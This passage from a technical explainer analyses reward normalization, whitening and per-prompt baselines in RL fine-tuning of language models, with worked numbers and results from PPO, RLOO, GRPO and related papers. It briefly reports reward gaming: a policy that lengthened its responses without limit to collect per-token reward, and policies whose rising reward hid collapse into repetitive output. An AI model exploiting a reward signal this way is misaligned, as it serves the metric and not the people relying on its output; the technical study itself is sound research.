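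A reproduction of the summarization work shows that the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes with four random seeds each. At 2.8 billion parameters, the mean score on the validation data was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds. The spread of the scores was much more stable, with a standard deviation of 1.4 that varied by 0.2 between seeds. At 6.9 billion parameters, the spread was 1.9. They used a KL coefficient of 0.05 for all sizes and did not divide the rewards by their spread in the main runs, so the penalty, relative to that spread, was about 40% stronger for the 2.8-billion model than for the 6.9-billion one. Dividing each model's rewards by their own fixed standard deviation would have removed this difference.

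Fixed statistics go out of date as the policy improves, whereas running statistics follow it. After $n$ rewards with mean $m$, the code processes a new reward $r$ by changing the mean to

$$m + \frac{r - m}{n+1},$$

and it updates the variance in a similar way. This estimate is much less noisy than one from a single batch, but it lags. If the average reward climbs steadily from 0 to 4 during training, the mean over the whole history is only 2 at the end, and the remaining 2 points stay in the rewards as a shared offset.

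Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested several ways to rescale rewards in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* and adopted running statistics in their PPO recipe, PPO-max. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model on 28,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. Dividing rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum, without subtracting a mean, gave much the same training curves as leaving the rewards unchanged. This is expected with an optimizer like Adam if there is no KL penalty whose balance with the reward could change, and these runs seem to have had none.

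Limiting the standardized rewards to a range from $-\delta$ to $\delta$ had a clearer effect: it made training more stable. A wider range let the policy change more and reach higher rewards later. Zheng and colleagues caution that higher rewards did not mean better responses according to human raters. Even the run with $\delta = 0.3$, which looked stable, showed the same upward trends as the runs where the model had collapsed into a few repetitive patterns. Only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy kept training stable for long. These were early experiments on a subset of the data, and the models were not trained to their best performance. The results suggest that rescaling rewards was less important than keeping the policy close to its starting point.

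When prompts have different offsets, clipping can also erase the differences between responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example, one prompt's responses scored 7, 7, 5 and 5, and the other's scored 5, 5, −1 and −1. After standardization, the first prompt's rewards are 1, 1, 0.33 and 0.33. Clipping with $\delta = 0.3$ turns all four into 0.3, so its better responses no longer get higher rewards than its worse ones. The second prompt's rewards become 0.3, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.3, which preserves the ranking. Zheng and colleagues recommend a looser limit.

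### Whitening the reward of every token

PPO code for language models usually gives each token its own reward. As Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Don't throw away your value model!*, each token receives its share of the KL penalty, and the last token also receives the reward model's score. They use the term "reward whitening" only for rescaling all these token rewards with the current batch's statistics.

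Huang and colleagues document the whitening function in OpenAI's 2019 code. It takes a list of values, computes their mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, and turns each value $v$ into

$$\frac{v - m}{\sqrt{s^2 + 10^{-8}}}.$$

If the `shift_mean` switch is on, the function returns these numbers, which have a mean of 0. Otherwise, it adds $m$ back, so the result has a standard deviation of 1 and its original mean. The code calls the function on the token rewards with the switch off, and later on the advantages with the switch on.

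Huang and colleagues don't explain why the two calls differ, but the reason may be that subtracting a constant $c$ from every token's reward lowers the returns of long responses more than those of short ones. The return of a response is the sum of its token rewards, so a response with $L$ tokens loses $cL$. Subtracting $c$ only from the final score lowers every return by $c$.

For example, suppose a batch contains a 20-token response with a score of 3 and an 80-token response with a score of 5. Without the KL penalty, the 100 token rewards are 98 zeros, a 3 and a 5, with a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.58.

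| Treatment | Return of the short response | Return of the long response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 |
| Subtract the mean score, 4, from the last token only | −1 | +1 |
| Subtract the mean token reward, 0.08, from every token | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| Whiten the token rewards, mean removed | +2.42 | −2.42 |
| Whiten the token rewards, mean added back | 4.02 | 3.98 |
| Divide the token rewards by 0.58 only | 5.19 | 8.66 |

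Subtracting the mean from every token's reward reverses the order of the two responses. The long response has the better score, but it loses 0.08 on each of its 80 tokens. A value function cannot correct this, because the rewards now favor ending early and a value function that predicts them accurately will reflect that.

Adding the mean back helps less than one might think. The function divides the centered values by $s$ but adds back the original, undivided $m$, so each token ends up with

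$$\frac{v}{s} + m\Big(1 - \frac{1}{s}\Big).$$

The second term still adds the same constant to every token. It disappears only if $s = 1$ or $m = 0$. In the example it is −0.06 per token, which turns the long response's lead into a near tie. Dividing by $s$ without centering avoids the problem.

In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, every continuation had exactly 24 tokens, so adding a constant to each token's reward changed all returns by the same amount and did no harm. Such a constant matters once the policy can choose when to stop. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) reports a case in which almost every token received a reward of zero or more and nothing distinguished the token that ends the response. The model learned to collect more reward by writing more, and its responses grew uncontrollably long. Moving the whole reward to the final token stopped the growth.

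Huang and colleagues compared training with and without reward whitening in their TL;DR reproduction, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With whitening, the models wrote shorter summaries and won fewer comparisons against the human-written references, as judged by GPT-3.5. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions had about the same win rate. Whitening seems to have lowered the overall win rate mainly by making summaries shorter. It is unclear whether that made them worse, since the judge may simply have preferred longer ones.

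The leftover constant could explain the shorter summaries, although Huang and colleagues didn't test this. Rescaling the rewards should have made little difference to the policy by itself, because they also whitened the advantages. The constant, however, can penalize length. Suppose each summary has 40 tokens and a score of 4.5, the score in one of their examples. Ignoring the KL penalty, the token rewards have a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.70, so the function subtracts about 0.05 from the return for each additional token. If the average score is negative, as it can be early in training, the constant is positive and favors longer summaries.

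### Whitening advantages, with and without a value function

Subtracting the mean from the advantages does not cause this problem. The code whitens the advantages after adding up the rewards, and each advantage multiplies the gradient of only one token. The mean therefore acts as an ordinary baseline, apart from a tiny error because the batch includes the response itself.

The batch mean can be a useful baseline early in training, when the value function is still poor. Huang and colleagues start the value network as a copy of the reward model, which was trained only on its output at the final token. For one sample summary, the reward model outputs 0.65 at the final token but mostly between −4 and −7 at earlier tokens. A value network with these weights predicts far too little reward, so nearly every advantage is too high by several points. Subtracting the batch mean removes most of that shared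 error until the network predicts better.

REINFORCE++ keeps the whitening of advantages but drops the value function. In its basic form the policy can write a single response per prompt. The advantage of token $t$ in a response with $T$ tokens is the reward minus the KL penalty from that token onward,

$$A_t = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

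where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the response and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $y_i$. The code then standardizes these numbers over the whole batch. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the statistics cover all tokens in the batch, so a long response has more influence on the mean than a short one.

This takes little compute, and it allows a batch of 1,024 responses to cover 1,024 different prompts instead of 256 prompts with four responses each. Using more prompts reduces the noise from sampling prompts, but differences between prompts stay in the advantages and add noise. This added noise did not clearly hurt the method in a test on chat prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Hu and colleagues measured a score of 46.7 for the method, against 44.6 for RLOO and 46.8 for GRPO, both with four responses per prompt.

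For harder tasks, such as solving mathematics problems with tools, Hu and colleagues recommend a variant that samples several responses per prompt, subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's group, and then standardizes the results over the batch. For the same two example prompts, the first step gives advantages of ±1 and ±3. Their standard deviation over the batch is 2.24, so the second step gives ±0.45 and ±1.34. The better responses now have positive advantages on both prompts, and the advantages on one prompt are still three times as large as on the other. The survey also lists Magistral, a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, among the methods that normalize in two steps.

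Hu and colleagues write that the basic version works best with symmetric rewards of −1 and 1, while the variant with a group mean also handles 0 and 1. This is hard to reconcile with their formula, because standardization cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards. If half of the answers are correct, for instance, correct answers get +1 and wrong ones −1 under both schemes. The choice can still matter through the KL penalty, because the same penalty is smaller relative to a gap of 2 between right and wrong answers than to a gap of 1. The reported advantage of symmetric rewards may therefore come from a weaker effective penalty rather than better centering.

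### The spread shrinks as the policy improves

When a policy has almost nothing left to learn, its updates should become small, but dividing by the standard deviation of the batch keeps their size steady. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) gives this as its main objection to whitening advantages.

Suppose the policy answers every question in a batch correctly, so all rewards are 1. The value function predicts 0.96 for half of the responses and 0.98 for the other half. The advantages are then 0.04 and 0.02, which give a tiny update, but whitening turns them into +1 and −1. The update is now 25 to 50 times larger and pushes the policy away from half of its correct answers, even though the batch contains no information about which answers are better. Qi and colleagues object particularly to the change of sign, because it discourages the policy from exploring responses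 that did well. The effect of subtracting the mean averages out over many batches, so the lasting damage comes from the amplified noise.

They tested this on a small dataset that a good training method should be able to master. It had 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model, a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, could already solve some of the time. They trained for 1,500 iterations with 1,024 responses each and tracked accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition whose problems were not in the training data. Training without advantage whitening reached a similar training reward to training with it, but AIME accuracy was higher and declined less from overfitting. With whitening, the largest advantages kept growing as the policy approached a perfect score.

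The test creates the conditions in which the objection should apply, but most training runs stop long before the policy solves every problem. On a larger dataset of about 40,300 problems, removing the whitening brought only modest gains. Qi and colleagues suggest that training had not yet converged, and they still recommend raw advantages as the default. In larger experiments, on models with 30 billion parameters, their recipe also outperformed a standard one with a value function. But their recipe also restricts the value function's predictions to the range of possible rewards, so those results can't show how much whitening contributes.

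Adam weakens the argument a little. If advantages shrink slowly over thousands of steps, Adam's running measure of gradient size shrinks with them, so the steps stay large even without whitening. Raw advantages still preserve differences between neighboring batches. A batch with several wrong answers leads to a larger step than one in which every answer is correct, whereas whitening gives both the same weight.

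The objection also doesn't apply equally to all forms of batch standardization. A standard deviation fixed before training never shrinks, and a running one shrinks slowly. When the code whitens reward model scores without a value function, differences between prompts keep the batch's standard deviation well above zero, even if all responses to each prompt are equally good. The update then consists largely of those differences, which are noise for the policy gradient.

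### Prompt offsets and the value function

As the earlier example with an offset of 30 showed, subtracting the batch mean removes only the part of the reward offsets that all prompts share. This limits the variance argument in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), which presents batch standardization as a remedy for unstable gradients from learned rewards.

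In PPO, the value function has to learn the differences in average reward between prompts, which whitening doesn't remove. If it learns them, whitening only adjusts the scale of the advantages. For the two example prompts, with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, a value function that predicts exactly 6 and 2 leaves advantages of ±1 and ±3, so whitening them gives the same result as the two-step variant of REINFORCE++.

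A value function that has learned only half of the difference predicts 5 and 3. The advantages are then 2, 2, 0 and 0 for the first prompt and 2, 2, −4 and −4 for the second. Their mean is already zero, so whitening only divides them by 2.45. The worse responses to the first prompt should become less likely, but their advantages stay at zero, so they contribute nothing to the policy gradient.

The accuracy of the predictions depends on how engineers train the value function. Zheng and colleagues found that PPO was more stable if they trained the value function for a while before the first policy update. Qi and colleagues gave the value function the correct answer to each mathematics problem, which the policy never receives. This made the predictions more accurate, and it doesn't bias the baseline because the answer is the same for every response to a problem. On the small dataset the policy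 began to overfit sooner, but on the larger one its accuracy on the competition problems improved.

Their results suggest that a well-trained value function can replace a group average. They compared their recipe, which samples one response per prompt, to a method that samples 16 and subtracts the group's mean reward. Both methods used the same total number of responses. The value function did better on the 40,300 problems and on one of the two larger models, and about equally well on the other. The comparison leaves out the memory and computing time that the value function needs.

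## Subtracting a baseline for each prompt and leaving the scale alone

The training code can estimate a prompt's average reward by sampling several responses, rather than training a value network to predict it. Subtracting this average from the responses' rewards removes the part they share and leaves the differences between them unchanged. The expected gradient is still that of the average reward, which is the main argument for not rescaling the rewards as well.

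### The leave-one-out baseline

For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the leave-one-out advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = r_i - b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, subtracts a baseline for each prompt and leaves the scale unchanged. Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed it in the 2019 workshop paper *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to preference training of language models in 2024.

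The baseline requires no extra responses, because each response contributes its own gradient and also helps set the baseline for the others.

Leaving the scored response out of the baseline keeps the gradient unbiased. The policy generates the $G$ responses independently, so $b_i$ does not depend on response $i$ and the general baseline proof applies. The expected gradient is correct even with $G = 2$, where the baseline is the reward of the one other response.

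The responses to the two prompts in the earlier examples scored 7, 7, 5, 5 and 5, 5, −1, −1. On the first prompt, a response that scored 7 has a baseline of $(7+5+5)/3 = 5.67$ and an advantage of +1.33, while a response that scored 5 has an advantage of −1.33. On the second prompt, the advantages are +4 and −4.

The advantage can also be written as an average of pairwise differences,

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} (r_i - r_j),$$

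so any per-prompt offset cancels exactly in every update. With two responses per prompt, the advantages are $r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2 - r_1$, the same reward difference that P3O uses.

### The full group mean gives the same advantages, slightly smaller

Many implementations subtract the plain mean $\mu$ of all $G$ rewards, including the response's own. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short proof that this differs from leave-one-out only by a constant. The rewards in the group add up to $r_i + (G-1)\,b_i$, so

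$$r_i - \mu = r_i - \frac{r_i + (G-1)\,b_i}{G} = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

Subtracting the full group mean multiplies each leave-one-out advantage by $(G-1)/G$, the shrinkage mentioned in the first section. The factor is 1/2 for two responses, 7/8 for eight and 31/32 for 32. In the example with four responses, the leave-one-out advantages of ±1.33 and ±4 become ±1 and ±3. Dividing the sum of the group's gradient terms by $G-1$ instead of $G$ undoes the shrinkage. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the RLOO objective this way.

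The two versions are no longer interchangeable when groups differ in size, for instance because the code discards responses that time out. Subtracting the mean of the whole group then scales the gradient by 7/8 for a prompt with eight remaining responses, but by 1/2 for a prompt with two. Leave-one-out avoids this unintended change in prompt weights.

Neither version changes the scale of the rewards, so their size remains a design decision. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) used RLOO with 32 responses per prompt to train models on mathematics. A correct answer earned 100 points, a wrong answer in the requested format 10, and anything else 0. Suppose one response in a group is correct and the other 31 are wrong but well formatted. The correct one gets an advantage of +90 and each of the others −2.9. If instead all 32 are wrong and one is also badly formatted,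 that one gets −10 and each of the others +0.3. The advantages in the second group are one ninth the size of those in the first, in line with the rewards the designers chose. Dividing each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards would have made them the same size in both groups.

### RLOO against PPO

The experiments that made RLOO popular are now mainly of historical interest. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on two preference datasets, one with summaries of Reddit posts and one with helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 then compared the models' responses to test prompts with reference responses from the datasets. The numbers are the percentages of comparisons that each method won:

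| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The moving average is the mean of all rewards so far in training, so it is the same for every prompt. RLOO beat it by 3.5 to 9.7 points, which is the most direct evidence in the table about per-prompt baselines. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because RLOO also samples extra responses and averages the gradient over two or four per prompt. Four responses were not reliably better than two.

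The 32-point gap to PPO on Llama is probably due more to that PPO run than to baselines. PPO's dialogue responses averaged only about 17 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four responses per prompt, which suggests that the run had gone wrong. Ahmadian and colleagues also note that they did not check GPT-4's preferences against people's. The results show that a much simpler method could match or beat PPO on these tasks, but they don't isolate the effect of the baseline, because PPO and RLOO differ in several other ways, including PPO's value network and RLOO's treatment of a whole response as one action.

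The same problem arises in comparisons between RLOO and GRPO. Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching and reading the web, with another language model judging whether its answers were correct. Averaged over three runs, RLOO reached a higher evaluation reward than GRPO. RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, but it also used only fresh responses, while the GRPO runs took several steps on responses from an older policy. Wan and colleagues found no clear difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant by Liu and colleagues that drops division by both the standard deviation and response length. They concluded that RLOO did better because it used fresh responses.

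### How accurate the baseline needs to be

An inaccurate baseline leaves the expected gradient correct but adds noise. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, measure this with the mean squared advantage. For a prompt with mean reward $\mu(x)$ and a baseline $b$ that doesn't depend on the scored response,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathbb{E}\big[(b - \mu(x))^2\big].$$

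The first term remains even with a perfect estimate of the mean, and the second comes from error in the estimate. The leave-one-out baseline averages $G-1$ rewards, so its squared error is $\mathrm{Var}(r)/(G-1)$. For a question that the policy answers correctly 30% of the time, the variance is 0.21, and the baseline's error adds another 0.21 with two responses, 0.07 with four and 0.03 with eight. The formula doesn't account for differences in gradient size between responses, but it shows why researchers have looked for better baselines mainly for small groups.

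ReMax, introduced in 2023, is one of the simplest alternatives. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its baseline as the reward of the greedy response, which the policy produces by always choosing the most probable next token. This response does not depend on what the policy samples, so its reward is a valid baseline, and subtracting it also removes any per-prompt offset.

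With 0/1 rewards, though, this baseline can only be 0 or 1. If the policy's success rate on a question is 30% and the greedy answer is wrong, the baseline's squared error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. That is lower than the expected error from using the reward of one other random response, but higher than from using the average of three. If the greedy answer is right, the error is 0.49. The greedy response also requires a full generation that is used only for the baseline, which is why Ahmadian and colleagues preferred RLOO. In a comparison of six methods by Zeng and colleagues, ReMax did only moderately well at every group size.

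### Weighting rewards by gradient size

As the first section noted, even the exact mean reward is not the best possible baseline. *DORA* (2026), which describes a training system that generates responses with several versions of the policy at once, expresses the best constant baseline as the mean plus a correction. For a single policy and prompt, the formula is

$$b^* = \mu(x) + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(r,\ \lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}.$$

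In the toy model, the worse response had the larger gradient, so the covariance was negative and the best baseline lay below the mean. For a real language model, the correction requires the gradient norm of each response. Training code normally computes only the sum of the gradients, and computing each one separately takes too much compute.

Response length offers a cheap substitute. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, assume that the gradients of different tokens are roughly orthogonal and have similar sizes. The squared gradient of a response is then proportional to its length $\ell$, and the baseline becomes a length-weighted mean:

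$$b = \frac{\sum_j \ell_j\, r_j}{\sum_j \ell_j}.$$

If two correct responses have 200 tokens each and two wrong ones have 600 each, the ordinary mean reward is 0.5, but the length-weighted mean is $400/1600 = 0.25$. Subtracting the length-weighted mean gives correct responses a multiplier of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25, so the multiplier is smaller in magnitude for the long responses, whose gradients are larger.

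This formula includes the response's own reward, which matters more here than in the ordinary mean. If $L$ is the total length of the group, including response $i$ multiplies its advantage by $1 - \ell_i/L$, compared with using a length-weighted mean of only the other responses. The factor is 0.875 for the short responses in the example and 0.625 for the long ones, so no single learning rate can correct it. A wrong 600-token response gets an advantage of −0.25 when it should get −0.4. The bias shrinks as the group grows, and leaving the scored response out of the baseline would remove it.

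Hao and colleagues compared their method with GRPO on mathematics problems, using eight responses per problem and a fresh batch for every step. The average accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 was 95.3% with their method and 95.1% with GRPO. It was 68.5% against 68.0% on the 2024 AIME, and 50.0% against 50.2% on the 2025 AIME. The chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct differed more on the 2025 AIME, at 85.3% against 81.3%, but that competition has only 30 problems. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, so the differences can't be attributed to the length weighting alone.

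Li and colleagues go further and give every token position its own baseline. For position $t$, they weight each response's reward by the sum of the squared gradient sizes of its tokens up to $t$. To avoid computing real gradients, they use only the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. If the model assigns probability $\pi(v)$ to each token $v$ and samples token $y_t$, their estimate of the squared gradient size is

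$$1 - 2\,\pi(y_t) + \sum_v \pi(v)^2.$$

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, sampling the likely one gives 0.02 and sampling the unlikely one gives 1.62. Responses with many surprising tokens therefore influence the baseline more. The approximation assumes that the gradient with respect to the model's last layer of outputs is proportional to the gradient with respect to all of its parameters.

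In their experiments, groups of 4 with this baseline matched the performance of groups of 32, and training used over 65% fewer tokens. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the comparison methods trained well for hundreds of steps and then collapsed when the gradient suddenly grew, while their method stayed stable. This is a much bigger effect than Hao and colleagues found, possibly because a lower-variance baseline matters most when training is close to breaking down.

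### Borrowing information from other prompts

With few responses per prompt, the group mean is noisy, while the batch mean is precise but ignores differences between prompts. Zeng and colleagues combine the two. Their baseline for a response is

$$b = (1-\lambda)\,\cdot\,(\text{mean of the other responses to the prompt}) + \lambda\,\cdot\,(\text{mean over all other prompts}).$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage, and Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that it can improve the joint estimation of several means. The best weight for a batch of $n$ prompts is

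$$\lambda = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s},$$

where $v$ is the average squared error of the leave-one-out mean and $s$ is the variance of the true mean rewards across prompts. The code estimates both from the other prompts in the batch. Nothing in the baseline then depends on the scored response, so the gradient stays unbiased.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average reward variance within a prompt is 1/6 and the variance between prompts is 1/12. In a large batch, $\lambda$ is then 0.67 for two responses per prompt, 0.40 for four and 0.22 for eight. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong and the average reward over the other prompts is 0.5. Ordinary leave-one-out gives each answer an advantage of 0. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the baseline is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and each answer gets −0.2. The method therefore produces updates even from groups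 whose answers all get the same reward, though on average over all groups these updates don't add a new direction to the gradient.

An offset in the reward model no longer cancels exactly. If the scores for one prompt rise by $C$, its advantages rise by $\lambda C$. But large offsets increase the differences between prompts, which raises $s$ and pushes $\lambda$ toward zero. The method therefore relies on the batch mean mostly when prompts have similar average rewards.

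Zeng and colleagues compared shrinkage with RLOO. With four responses per question, shrinkage improved accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms. On logic puzzles the gains ranged from 4.8% to 15.2%. Shrinkage also reduced the variance of the gradient by 11% to 67% in the four runs in which they measured it. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a learned reward model, it raised the win rate on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 55.3% to 56.7%.

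They also compared six baselines on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters and five random seeds:

| Responses per question | Shrinkage | Range of the other five methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.2% | 53.7–54.8% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 55.3–56.5% |
| 8 | 58.9% | 57.2–58.3% |

The advantage over the best alternative was less than one point in each row. All methods gained more from increasing the number of responses from two to eight than from changing the baseline. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) derives a similar mixture for another problem, learning how a model should schedule its sampling for each text prompt. It also reports lower gradient variance than with leave-one-out.

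### Remembering earlier responses to the same prompt

A running estimate allows a separate baseline for each prompt even when the model generates only one new response to it. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) keep a discounted count $\alpha$ of correct answers and a discounted count $\beta$ of wrong ones for each training question. They compute the baseline, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, before counting the new answer, so it cannot depend on that answer.

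After each answer, the code multiplies both counts by a factor $\rho$ below 1, then adds 1 to $\alpha$ if the answer was correct or to $\beta$ if it was wrong. If $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 6$, the baseline is 0.25 and a correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75. With $\rho = 0.9$, the counts become 2.8 and 5.4 and the next baseline is 0.34. The factor $\rho$ falls as the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that last answered the question grows, so old answers lose weight faster when the policy has changed more. This addresses the staleness of fixed reference scores. Xu and Ding set the initial estimate by sampling eight answers to each question before training.

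The method doesn't require waiting for a whole group to finish, which helps when some responses involve many calls to external tools. In a simulation by Xu and Ding, collecting 24 responses took 112 seconds without groups and 486 seconds with them. Part of the speedup came from starting 48 responses and keeping the first 24 to finish. In real training, that rule would favor quick responses and could bias the gradient, even with a perfect baseline.

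On five mathematics competitions, a Qwen3-8B model that could run Python code answered 56.0% of questions correctly on average after training with Xu and Ding's method, and 55.7% after training with GRPO. The difference was larger, 63.8% against 60.4%, when the model gave 32 answers to each question and the most common one counted. These results reflect more than the baseline, because Xu and Ding also whiten the advantages over the batch and choose questions with probability roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}$, where $\hat p$ is the estimated success rate. Unlike the whitening, this choice of questions changes the relative weights of prompts, favoring questions of medium difficulty.

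### Is the group mean biased against hard prompts?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that group baselines bias the estimated advantage in groups whose rewards are not all equal, the only groups that change the policy. In these groups, the estimate is on average too low for hard questions (success rate $p$ below 1/2) and too high for easy ones ($p$ above 1/2).

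Take a hard question with $p = 0.1$ and a group of eight answers. A group that is not silent contains at least one correct answer, so its mean is at least 0.125, which is already above the true success rate. On average, the mean of such a group is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p \mid \text{not silent}] = \frac{p - p^G}{1 - (1-p)^G - p^G} = \frac{0.1}{0.5695} \approx 0.176.$$

The baseline is therefore 0.076 too high on average, which makes the advantages 0.076 too low on average. With 32 answers, the conditional mean would be only 0.104. By symmetry, the baseline for a question with $p = 0.9$ and eight answers is 0.076 too low.

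Yang and colleagues conclude that training learns too little from correct answers to hard questions and punishes wrong answers to easy ones too lightly. Their closed-form results allow a check of this claim for the hard question:

| Answer | True advantage, $r - p$ | Group mean, all groups | Group mean, non-silent groups | Leave-one-out, non-silent groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
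| Wrong | −0.100 | −0.088 | −0.168 | −0.192 |

With the group mean as the baseline, a correct answer gets 0.788 instead of its true advantage of 0.9. This reduction is almost exactly the factor of 7/8 that comes from including the answer's own reward in the mean, which applies to every prompt and disappears with leave-one-out. Selecting non-silent groups has practically no effect on correct answers to a hard question, because a correct answer is in a silent group only if all eight answers are correct.

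The selection affects the wrong answers. They are penalized too heavily in non-silent groups, where they receive −0.168, and too lightly in silent groups, where they receive 0. The average over both is −0.088, or 7/8 of the true value.

The same cancellation applies to the whole gradient. If $g$ is the update from one group, a silent group contributes $g = 0$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = P(\text{not silent})\;\mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{not silent}], \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \mathbb{E}[g \mid \text{not silent}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{P(\text{not silent})}.$$

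Restricting attention to non-silent groups multiplies a prompt's expected gradient by a positive number without changing its direction. For the hard question, the number is $1/0.57 \approx 1.76$. The updates that do occur are larger on average than the mean over all groups, which exactly makes up for the 43% of groups that contribute nothing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that without the restriction, the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the success rate. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that training with a group mean neglects hard questions.

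The factor of 1.76 can matter if the training code replaces silent groups. If the code keeps drawing new groups of eight for the same question until one is not silent, every question contributes one non-silent group. The hard question's expected gradient is then 1.76 times as large as it would otherwise be, compared with 1.01 times for a question with $p = 0.5$, so hard questions gain weight. If the code instead replaces silent groups with groups for other randomly chosen questions, hard questions appear less often in the final batch, and the relative weights do not change.

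### Reweighting by difficulty

To correct the bias, Yang and colleagues multiply each advantage by a factor that depends on the question's difficulty. They keep a running estimate $m$ of the policy's success rate over whole batches and compare it with the group's success rate $\hat p$. The factor is a constant times

$$e^{+|\hat p - m|} \quad \text{or} \quad e^{-|\hat p - m|}.$$

The sign is plus for correct answers on questions harder than average ($\hat p < m$) and for wrong answers on questions easier than average, and minus for the others. With $m = 0.5$ and a constant of 1, a group with one correct answer out of eight has a factor of 1.45 for the correct answer and 0.69 for the wrong ones, which changes their advantages from +0.875 and −0.125 to +1.27 and −0.09.

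This changes what the policy learns to do. For 0/1 rewards, the expected update on a prompt is

$$(a_1 - a_0)\,\nabla_\theta\, p,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the average advantages that a correct and a wrong answer receive, taken over all groups, silent ones included. The formula holds because raising the probability of correct answers lowers that of wrong answers by the same amount. With leave-one-out, $a_1 - a_0$ is $(1-p) + p = 1$ for every prompt, so all prompts have equal weight. With the reweighting applied to group-mean advantages, $m = 0.5$ and eight answers, the weight of a question with $p = 0.1$ is about 28% higher than that of a question with $p = 0.5$. A question with $p = 0.9$ gets the same increase. The method therefore moves weight toward both very hard and very easy questions, which is a different objective from the average success rate.

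The results were nevertheless good. Yang and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The table gives the average scores with GRPO:

| Model | Mathematics, GRPO | Mathematics, reweighted | Programming, GRPO | Programming, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.5 | 48.7 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.6 | 52.5 | 72.2 | 74.6 |
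| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.7 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 48.4 |

With two variants of GRPO, the average mathematics scores also rose by 0.9 to 2.7 points, although a few individual benchmarks declined slightly. Only part of the gain came from the running estimate. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the average was 46.5 without reweighting, between 47.8 and 48.1 with $m$ fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, and 48.7 with the running estimate.

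These experiments start from GRPO, which already divides by the standard deviation, so they don't test the reweighting against a plain per-prompt baseline. On MATH-500, the gain came from the hardest problems, where accuracy rose by 3.4 points, while accuracy on easier problems stayed about the same. Yang and colleagues read this as indirect evidence of the bias, but giving extra weight to correct answers on hard problems could improve accuracy on them even if the original gradient was unbiased.

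## Dividing by the spread of rewards within each prompt

Subtracting a per-prompt baseline doesn't change the spread of a prompt's rewards, so a prompt with widely spread rewards changes the policy more than one whose rewards are close together. GRPO removes this difference by also dividing the centered rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt.

### The GRPO algorithm

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where it trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems. One training step works as follows:

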